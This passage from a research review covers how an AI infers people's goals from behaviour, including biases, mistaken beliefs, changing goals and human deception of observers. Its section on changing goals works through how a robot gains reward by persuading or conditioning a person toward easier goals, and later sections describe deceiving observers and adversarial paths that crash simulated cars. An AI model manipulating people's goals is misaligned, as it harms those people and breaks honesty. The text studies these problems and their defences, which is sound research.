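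A neural network modelled how the person plans. In one method, it learned from 7,000 grids with the true rewards supplied, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method used no true rewards for the simulated people. The network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, and then the researchers adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the people's behaviour. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way in every grid.

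Each method was scored by how much true reward an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Learning people's biases improved the average score. The method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the method without them 86.4%, while the same network scored 79.7% if it assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% if it assumed that everyone was optimal.

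The table gives results for the simulated people who planned optimally. It also shows how often each method predicted their actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved.

| Method | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning formula, nothing learned about the person | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from grids with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
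| Planner that started as optimal, then adjusted | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner learned with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted people's actions best learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Without a starting assumption, the network could explain the behaviour with any combination of planner and reward, and the combination it learned still predicted behaviour after the walls moved. This result illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and is a reason not to judge inferred goals by predictive accuracy. The exact formula inferred goals well but predicted actions poorly, possibly because several actions were often equally good and it didn't predict which one a person would take.

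Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner. This holds for most of the noise-free people. But the exact planner earned only 8.7% with Boltzmann-rational people and averaged 71.9% across all types, well below both learning methods. An exact planner is the better choice only when its assumptions roughly fit the person.

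Even the method that uses known rewards needs someone to supply them, for example by assigning people tasks. The robot must then assume that people make the same kinds of mistake when they pursue their own goals. Shah and colleagues consider that a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### When mistakes are informative

If the robot knows what kinds of mistakes a person tends to make, those mistakes can reveal more about what the person wants than perfect choices would. Suppose options A and B are equally far away and A is worth 1. A perfectly rational person will always choose B, whether it is worth 1.1 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ will choose B 52% of the time if it is worth 1.1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 3, so the robot can infer how much more they value B from how often they choose A.

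*Human irrationality* tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, as long as the observer knew the bias.

The same happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so an observer gained only 0.004 of the 1.39 nats needed to identify the reward. The observer gained 0.70 nats from drivers who planned three steps ahead, because those who cared enough about speed drove off the road to overtake.

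Wrong assumptions about a person's bias removed this advantage. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than keeping the prior. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another gave better results than that assumption.

These findings are average errors over a short list of reward functions, which is probably why they are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems. All the people were simulated, because researchers can't find out a real person's true rewards without assuming something about how people act or answer questions.

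### Mistaken beliefs

Some behaviour that looks irrational makes sense given what the person believes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and so delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

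A robot can allow for this by inferring the person's goal together with their picture of the world, $m$:

$$P(g, m \mid b_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(m) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(b_k \mid s_k, g, m)$$

Suppose one person in ten has the two ends of the corridor mixed up. Someone who wants A and thinks it is on the right walks the same way as someone who wants B and knows where it is. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors for the goals, the robot's probability that the person wants B is 0.89 after two steps right, and it never rises above 0.90, however long the person keeps walking.

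However, a person with a mistaken belief, unlike a perverse planner, should act differently when given new information. The robot could tell the person that B is at this end, and if they turn round, they probably wanted A. One well-chosen intervention can therefore reveal more than watching any number of further steps, as long as the person hears the robot, trusts it and responds sensibly. These are also assumptions about the planner, but they are easier to accept than the assumption that people never get lost.

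Inferring beliefs is hard in practice, as Doering and colleagues found with their simulated walkers.

People can also be uncertain about their own preferences. Someone who has never been in either room may visit both to compare them. A robot that assumes the person already has a settled goal would conclude that they are indifferent, even though they are about to develop a strong preference. Avoiding this mistake would require $m$ to include what the person thinks they might like.

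### Keeping every reward function that fits

A more cautious approach is to keep all the reward functions that fit instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for a group of imperfect people. They don't model how each person goes wrong. Someone only has to state a cap $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward person $k$ loses by acting imperfectly. Writing $J_r(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward function $r$, the set that remains is

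$$\Big\{\, r \;:\; \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every person } k \,\Big\}$$

Suppose someone in the corridor finishes at B on 90% of walks. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values of reaching A and B, with $a + b = 1$, and ignore the effort of walking. If B is worth more, the person loses $0.1(b-a)$ on average by sometimes going to A. If A is worth more, they lose $0.9(a-b)$ on average by usually going to B. The cap affects what the robot can conclude.

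| Cap on the person's loss | Values of $b$ that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 1 |

The cap is a normative assumption, and the robot's conclusions depend on it. The robot can rule out a strong preference for A if the cap is 0.1, but can rule out nothing if it is 0.9. With a cap of 0, the robot treats the occasional trips to A as perfectly rational and concludes that the person has no preference.

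Kim and colleagues prove that adding more people never enlarges the set, because each person only adds a condition. With enough variety among the people, the set can come close to the one the robot would infer from a perfectly rational person, even if nobody in the group is nearly optimal. The proof requires every cap to be true. It also requires some people to lose almost as much as their caps allow, because a loose cap rules out little.

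A reward function that values everything equally is uninformative, but it fits any behaviour because nobody can do badly under it. The researchers therefore need a further rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit, and behaviour doesn't determine that rule either.

### Goals that change

The discussion so far has assumed that a person has one goal, but people can want different things at different times. In the standard example, given by Shah and colleagues, people typically choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. After 30 days, however, some of them would choose $100 immediately over $110 the next day.

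A robot could learn to predict this reversal perfectly and still be unable to determine whether it should help the person keep to the plan or abandon it. The person made both choices, so treating the later one as a mistake assumes that the earlier preference has more authority.

The problem gets worse when the robot can change what a person wants. In the assistance game, the person's goal stayed fixed. If the goal can depend on the robot's action $a$, the robot has to plan with a probability $p(g' \mid g, a)$ of the next goal $g'$ given the current goal $g$, and it can choose actions for their effect on the next goal.

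Suppose a person wants pasta, which the robot can help with successfully 60% of the time. Toast would succeed every time. By mentioning toast repeatedly, the robot can talk the person into it with probability 0.8. If success means satisfying whatever the person wants at the end, the expected reward for persuasion is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.92$$

compared with 0.6 for simply helping with pasta. The robot gains by making the goal easier to satisfy, even if its inference is perfect at every moment. It doesn't need an explicit aim of persuading people, any more than the air hockey robot needed one to steer its opponent.

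Scoring the outcome by the original goal would remove this incentive. Toast would then be worth nothing, so persuasion would be worth only 0.12. But the robot would keep boiling pasta for someone who had just remembered that their guest can't eat wheat. It would need to distinguish a real change of mind from one it had caused by pestering, but the person may ask for toast in the same words either way.

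Armstrong and Mindermann show that uncertainty about changes in what a person wants can give an agent a reason to cause them. They mention manipulative advertising, where a system gets people to buy something and then concludes from the purchase that they like it. In their model, an agent can either leave a person alone or override their behaviour so that they act as if they had a reward function the agent chose. Afterwards, one cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether they acquired the new reward function or kept the old one but no longer act on it.

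Suppose the robot conditions the cook to press a "thanks" button after every meal. It gives a probability of only 0.05 to the idea that the cook now values pressing the button, in which case the outcome would be worth 1. Otherwise the outcome is worth 0.59, slightly less than the 0.60 from leaving the cook alone, because pressing the button is a small nuisance. The expected value of conditioning the cook is

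$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.59 = 0.61$$

The robot therefore gains by doing it, even though, by its own estimate, the cook almost certainly doesn't care about the button. It can search for the new goal that makes this calculation most favourable, which will tend to be easy to satisfy and barely interfere with the old one.

If the person is already irrational, the agent has an even more direct reason to interfere, because it could increase the reward they really care about by making their choices for them. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their own behaviour serves their reward function badly. By that definition, a robot that leaves an imperfect cook alone also overrides the cook, because it could have made them perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework has no concept of self-determination, which it would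 need to distinguish leaving someone alone from taking control of them.

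## What happens when people hide or fake their goals?

A person who knows that a robot infers goals from behaviour can choose actions to influence what the robot believes. Careless people also mislead an observer, but their mistakes don't depend on what the observer will conclude, so many of them cancel out over a long series of actions. A deceiver's misleading actions don't cancel out, because they all support the same false conclusion.

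### Two steps in the wrong direction

Suppose someone in the corridor wants room A, and the robot works for a rival who will claim whichever room the robot names. The person takes two steps right. With $\beta = 1$, the robot gives B a probability of 0.98, and the rival sets off for B. The person then turns round. After they take two steps left, the robot considers the two rooms equally likely again, because the person is back where they started. The feint has added four steps to their route to A.

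The robot allowed for the possibility that someone who wants A would step right twice. It treated the two steps as independent slips, which occur together in about one walk in 70.

A more confident model gives more weight to each step a person takes, so it infers honest people's goals faster but is also easier to mislead. If the robot names a room once that room's probability reaches 95%, a deceiver needs two false steps when $\beta = 1$ and six when $\beta = 0.25$, so the feint adds four steps in the first case and 12 in the second.

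One extra term in the Boltzmann formula can describe people who care what an observer thinks:

$$\pi(b \mid s,g) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\big[\,Q_g(s,b) + \kappa \ln P(g \mid b,s)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $P(g \mid b,s)$ is the probability that an observer who starts with equal priors and expects ordinary behaviour assigns to the person's true goal after this one step. $\kappa$ is positive for someone who wants to be understood and negative for someone who doesn't. The table shows the results for the corridor with $\beta = 1$.

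| $\kappa$ | Chance of a step towards the person's own goal | Effect on the observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | The goal is clearer than usual |
| 0 | 0.88 | Ordinary behaviour |
| −1 | 0.50 | The steps carry no information |
| −2 | 0.12 | The steps point to the wrong room |

The walker in the last row moves exactly like the perverse planner with $\beta = -1$, who reliably picks worse steps. The two should behave differently when they think nobody is watching, because a deceiver would then go straight to the room they want.

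### Planning a deceptive path

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, worked out how long a person can keep an observer guessing. Their observer ranks the possible goals by

$$c(n, g) - c(s, g)$$

where $c$ is the cost of the cheapest path between two places, $s$ is the start and $n$ is the person's current position. A lower number means a more likely goal. The ranking depends only on where the person is, not on how they got there, just as only the difference between right and left steps matters in the corridor. A deceiver can therefore draw a map in advance of which goal the observer will favour at every spot.

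There are two basic tactics. In "showing the false", the person makes a decoy look more likely than the real goal. In "hiding the real", they only keep the real goal from standing out. Either way, a path that the observer can see to its end must give the goal away eventually. Masters and Sardina call the last place where it hasn't yet done so the last deceptive point. Its distance from the real goal $g^*$ is at least

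$$\min_{g'} \; \frac{c(g^*, g') + c(s, g^*) - c(s, g')}{2}$$

In the corridor, with each room $d$ steps from the middle, this is $(2d + d - d)/2 = d$. The person reveals their goal as soon as they are closer to A than they were at the start, so they have to walk away from A to deceive anyone.

Now suppose A and B are neighbouring doors at the far end of a hall, four steps apart and each ten steps from the entrance. The minimum distance is $(4 + 10 - 10)/2 = 2$. The person can walk straight ahead for eight steps and turn towards their own door only for the last two. That takes ten steps, the same as any direct route, so the deception doesn't make the walk longer.

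Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems from video game maps. The best honest paths had an average path cost of 215.9. Going to a decoy first and then to the real goal raised the average by 74%, to 375.2. A planner that avoided every spot where the observer would favour the real goal found paths that averaged 248.7, 15% more than the honest paths, and stayed deceptive for as long as the map allowed.

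These results apply to a simulated observer that doesn't account for deception or keep track of the route. Masters and Sardina point out that a human who saw someone reach the decoy and carry on would immediately know it wasn't the goal. Their model would keep inferring the wrong goal for much longer. A recurrent model could in principle keep a record that the person had walked past the decoy.

### Reasoning one level deeper

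An observer who expects deception can discount what they see. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer and a seller who reason about each other to different depths. The buyer starts between an apple and an orange, walks to one and eats it. The seller watches, then sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

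The simplest buyer ignores the seller, and the simplest seller assumes it is dealing with such a buyer. This seller uses inverse planning to infer what the buyer values. If the buyer walks eight steps for the apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges slightly less than 8. A buyer one level up predicts this inference and accounts for it when planning.

Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. After subtracting 1 for each step, fetching the orange is worth 0.5 and fetching the apple is worth −0.5. An honest buyer therefore takes the orange, and then pays about 9 for the next one. A deceptive buyer takes the apple, which leaves it 1 worse off at first. If the seller responds by charging 5 for each fruit, the buyer saves about 4 on the next orange. The buyer's objective includes only the value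 of the fruit, the walking and the prices, so this deception comes from ordinary reward maximisation.

A seller one level higher expects this deception. When one fruit is so close that a deceptive buyer would take it regardless of taste, this seller ignores the choice and keeps the prices equal. But if the buyer walks a long way to the other fruit, the seller treats that as even stronger evidence of preference than before, because only a buyer who wanted that fruit would give up the chance to bluff. The buyer at the next level has few new ways to deceive this seller and behaves much like the earlier deceptive buyer.

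In the corridor, if everyone who wants A begins with two steps right, an observer who knows this learns nothing from those steps. If only one in five of them does it, the observer's belief in B after two steps right should be 0.79 instead of 0.98. For a robot that gains 1 by preparing the right room and loses 3 by preparing the wrong one, the expected value of helping falls from 0.93 to 0.14. People who feint therefore delay help for those who really want B.

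Deeper reasoning quickly requires much more computation. With $M$ possible models of the other agent, reasoning to level $k$ means solving about $M^k$ planning problems. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of only 1.6 levels. An observer can also reason too deeply for its partner. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious simulated agents concluded that a sincere partner was tricking them, and lost reward as a result.

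### Noticing that no honest type fits

An observer who can't reason at the deceiver's level may still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on this idea and tests it in a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

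The receiver knows of three types of sender. Two care about their own earnings and will raise a low offer after a refusal. The third makes offers at random, so the receiver does best to accept them all. A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which makes it look random, and then offering very little.

Bayes' rule doesn't help the receiver here, because a random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. A random sender is therefore as likely to make 12 offers of 0.1 as any other sequence of 12, so low offers never count as evidence against the hypothesis that the sender is random. In the simulations, the deceiver kept 40–70% more than the receiver expected.

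The defence adds two checks for each known type. The first simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compares how well they and the sender's actual offers compress with an ordinary file-compression program. A long run of identical offers usually compresses much better than random ones. The second checks whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range that the type would normally produce. If the sender fails for every type, the receiver refuses all further offers. This hurts both players, but a deceiver who can predict the refusal has a reason not to trigger it.

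With one choice of thresholds, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceiver still posed as a random sender, but to avoid detection it had to vary its offers and make them more generous. In a second game, where one player's gain was the other's loss, a player who had been losing 2 per round noticed the mismatch, switched to the safest available move and broke even.

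Strict thresholds also flagged senders who really were random. These senders don't respond to refusals, so the receiver lost the money. No single setting was best against every kind of sender. All the players were simulated agents with hand-written models.

False alarms matter more when deception is rare. Suppose one visitor in 100 is deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of deceptive visitors but also flags 5% of honest ones. Only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. It is hard to know what rate of deception to assume, because people vary a great deal. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites evidence that some people tell the truth whatever the payoff while others always lie, and that people are generally poor at detecting deception.

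The robot also can't tell from an alarm what the person wants, or even whether they are being deceptive. The same mismatch can occur when someone is inconsistent without meaning to deceive, or when their goal is missing from the robot's list. And some people have good reasons to hide a goal, such as a cook making a surprise birthday cake.

### Finding the spies in Avalon

In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) reported an early success against people who were hiding their aims. Their agent, DeepRole, plays *The Resistance: Avalon*, a board game in which three of five players secretly belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The players vote on who goes on each mission. Those on the mission then vote secretly on whether it succeeds, and a single vote to fail makes it fail. Resistance players must vote for success, while spies can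 vote either way. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless the spies can then identify Merlin, a Resistance player who knew from the start who the spies were.

There are 60 ways to assign the roles. DeepRole keeps a probability for each assignment $\rho$ and updates it from the public history $h$:

$$\mu(\rho \mid h) \;\propto\; \mu(\rho)\; \mathbb{1}[\rho \text{ is possible given } h]\; \prod_{i=1}^{5} \pi_i(h \mid \rho)$$

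where $\pi_i(h \mid \rho)$ is the probability that player $i$ would have acted as they did if the roles were $\rho$. This is inverse planning with a different model of the players. In place of Boltzmann rationality, DeepRole uses strategies computed by a method that repeatedly shifts probability towards moves that would have worked better. A spy's strategy in this model already includes voting for success to avoid suspicion.

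The indicator in the middle rules out pairs of spies by deduction. A Resistance player knows that both spies are among the other four players, which leaves six possible pairs. If two of those four go on a mission and it fails with one vote against, at least one of them is a spy, so the two who stayed behind can't be the pair. If spies always voted to fail, the two who went couldn't be the pair either, because there would have been two votes against. Two votes against would identify both spies for certain, however convincingly they had behaved before.

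DeepRole learned entirely by playing against itself. On a public website, it won 60.0% of 80 games with four human players, while a human in the same position won 48.1%. Its belief had usually converged quickly on the true spies in games where three missions succeeded, but often had not identified them in games where three failed. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) later solved several versions of Avalon exactly, with up to six players.

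Avalon is easier than a kitchen in one important way, because DeepRole had to infer who the spies were but was given their goal and every move they were allowed to make. It also did not use the chat, where human players could accuse each other and defend themselves.

### Fooling a learned predictor

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested networks that learn from driving recordings to predict where a car is going. It searched for small changes to the car's recent path that would mislead them, and found the models generally vulnerable. Their errors could make a self-driving car brake hard. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle dynamics to keep the misleading paths realistic. These paths still raised prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation they could make the self-driving car leave the road or hit another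 vehicle.

Training a predictor on misleading paths helps. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a predictor trained on these paths and on more varied ordinary data performed 46% better on misleading paths and only 3% worse on normal ones. But the misleading paths were worst cases found by a computer search. A real driver who wanted to mislead the car would also have to reach a destination, and would know much less about the car's predictor.

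*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent could hide its destination from an observer that learns. The observer, a recurrent network, saw roughly the first half of each path across a grid and guessed which of five goals the agent was heading for. After each walk, it received the true goal and updated itself. An agent with a fixed deceptive strategy did well at first, but the observer learned its patterns over 400 walks. An agent that changed its strategy after every walk also did worse over time if it only reacted to the observer's latest guess.

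The most successful agent learned a starting strategy that it could adapt quickly as the observer changed. It kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower than any other agent did, though its paths were slightly longer. It was also shown the observer's guess after every walk, which is an unusual advantage. In a related test, where simulated pirates chased the agent towards its predicted goal, they caught even this agent more often as the observer gained experience.

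This observer has a memory, like an RSSM, but it only predicts goals and doesn't simulate the future. None of these experiments tested an RSSM against a deceptive partner. The language models described earlier played games against opponents with hidden strategies, but that isn't quite the same problem, because a hidden strategy isn't necessarily meant to create a false belief.

The training loss suggests that an RSSM trained only on honest corridor walkers would come closer to the exact posterior the better it learned, so two steps right would mislead it just as easily. Adding deceivers to the training data should make its inferences more cautious, but only about the tricks in those data and only in proportion to how often they appeared.

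### Exaggerating to be understood

People also adjust their behaviour for an observer's benefit, as when they help an assistant by showing it what they want. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) use this idea to make animations in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*. In one example, a baby wants a cupcake to the west, but there is also candy to the south. Crawling south first might be the more efficient way to reach the cupcake, but an actor playing the baby should go west, because viewers would otherwise think the baby wanted the candy.

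Their program searches for the animation that produces a chosen belief in a simulated viewer. For a robot that is supposed to look helpful, it maximises

$$\sum_{t} P(\text{robot is helping} \mid \text{moves up to } t)$$

A helpful robot that only planned efficiently looked indifferent, because it walked to its own target while the other character managed alone. The optimised robot pushed the other character to its target and then stepped back. In one study, viewers were nine times as likely to identify the relationship between two characters correctly from the optimised animations.

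The same program can also make a robot act deceptively. When the researchers asked for a robot that seemed helpful in the first half and hostile in the second, the program produced one that pushed the other character towards a target, kept pushing and trapped it against a wall.

An observer therefore has to decide whether someone is acting normally or exaggerating. Someone in the corridor with $\kappa = 1$ takes 98% of their steps towards their own room to make the goal obvious. After they take one step right, a robot that assumes they are walking normally gives B a probability of 0.88, when the correct value is 0.98. A robot that assumes exaggeration makes the opposite mistake with an ordinary walker, giving B 0.98 instead of 0.88.

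With the earlier payoffs and a penalty of 0.1 for waiting one more step, the literal robot waits when it should have helped at once, and loses 0.06 on average. The other robot helps when it should have waited, and loses 0.11. Reading people literally is safer in this case, though different payoffs could reverse the result. A literal reading can also lead the robot to infer the wrong goal, not just leave it unsure. For example, someone who swings wide to the left to show that they want the left-hand door may seem to be heading for a window beyond it.

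### What makes deception harder

The robot is best protected when a false signal requires wasted effort. A cook who wants the robot to expect soup can fill a pot without wasting effort, since pasta needs one too, but to keep up the pretence they would soon have to chop vegetables they don't intend to use. A robot is harder to fool if it gives more weight to actions that would be wasted if the goal were fake, as the sceptical seller did with long walks.

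A designer can sometimes rearrange the environment so that the routes to different goals separate earlier, for example by moving the two doors in the hall further apart. This exposes people who only try to stay ambiguous. But Masters and Sardina warn that it can also help someone who heads straight for a decoy, because the false signal arrives earlier too.

Repeated encounters help if the robot eventually finds out what the person wanted. An honest walker who wants A begins with two steps to the right on about one walk in 70, so the chance of three such walks in a row is about 1 in 350,000. After seeing three, the robot can stop trusting that person's first steps. The experiment with the learning observer showed that this works much better against someone who repeats a trick than against someone who keeps inventing new ones.

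Evidence from another source can correct a belief that the person's movements have distorted. Suppose the robot finds a booking for room A in the person's name, and such a booking is 100 times as likely if they want A as if they want B. If the person has taken two steps right, the booking lowers the probability that they want B from 0.98 to 0.35. The person could also fake the booking, but they would have to know that the robot checks bookings, and they might lose the room they wanted.
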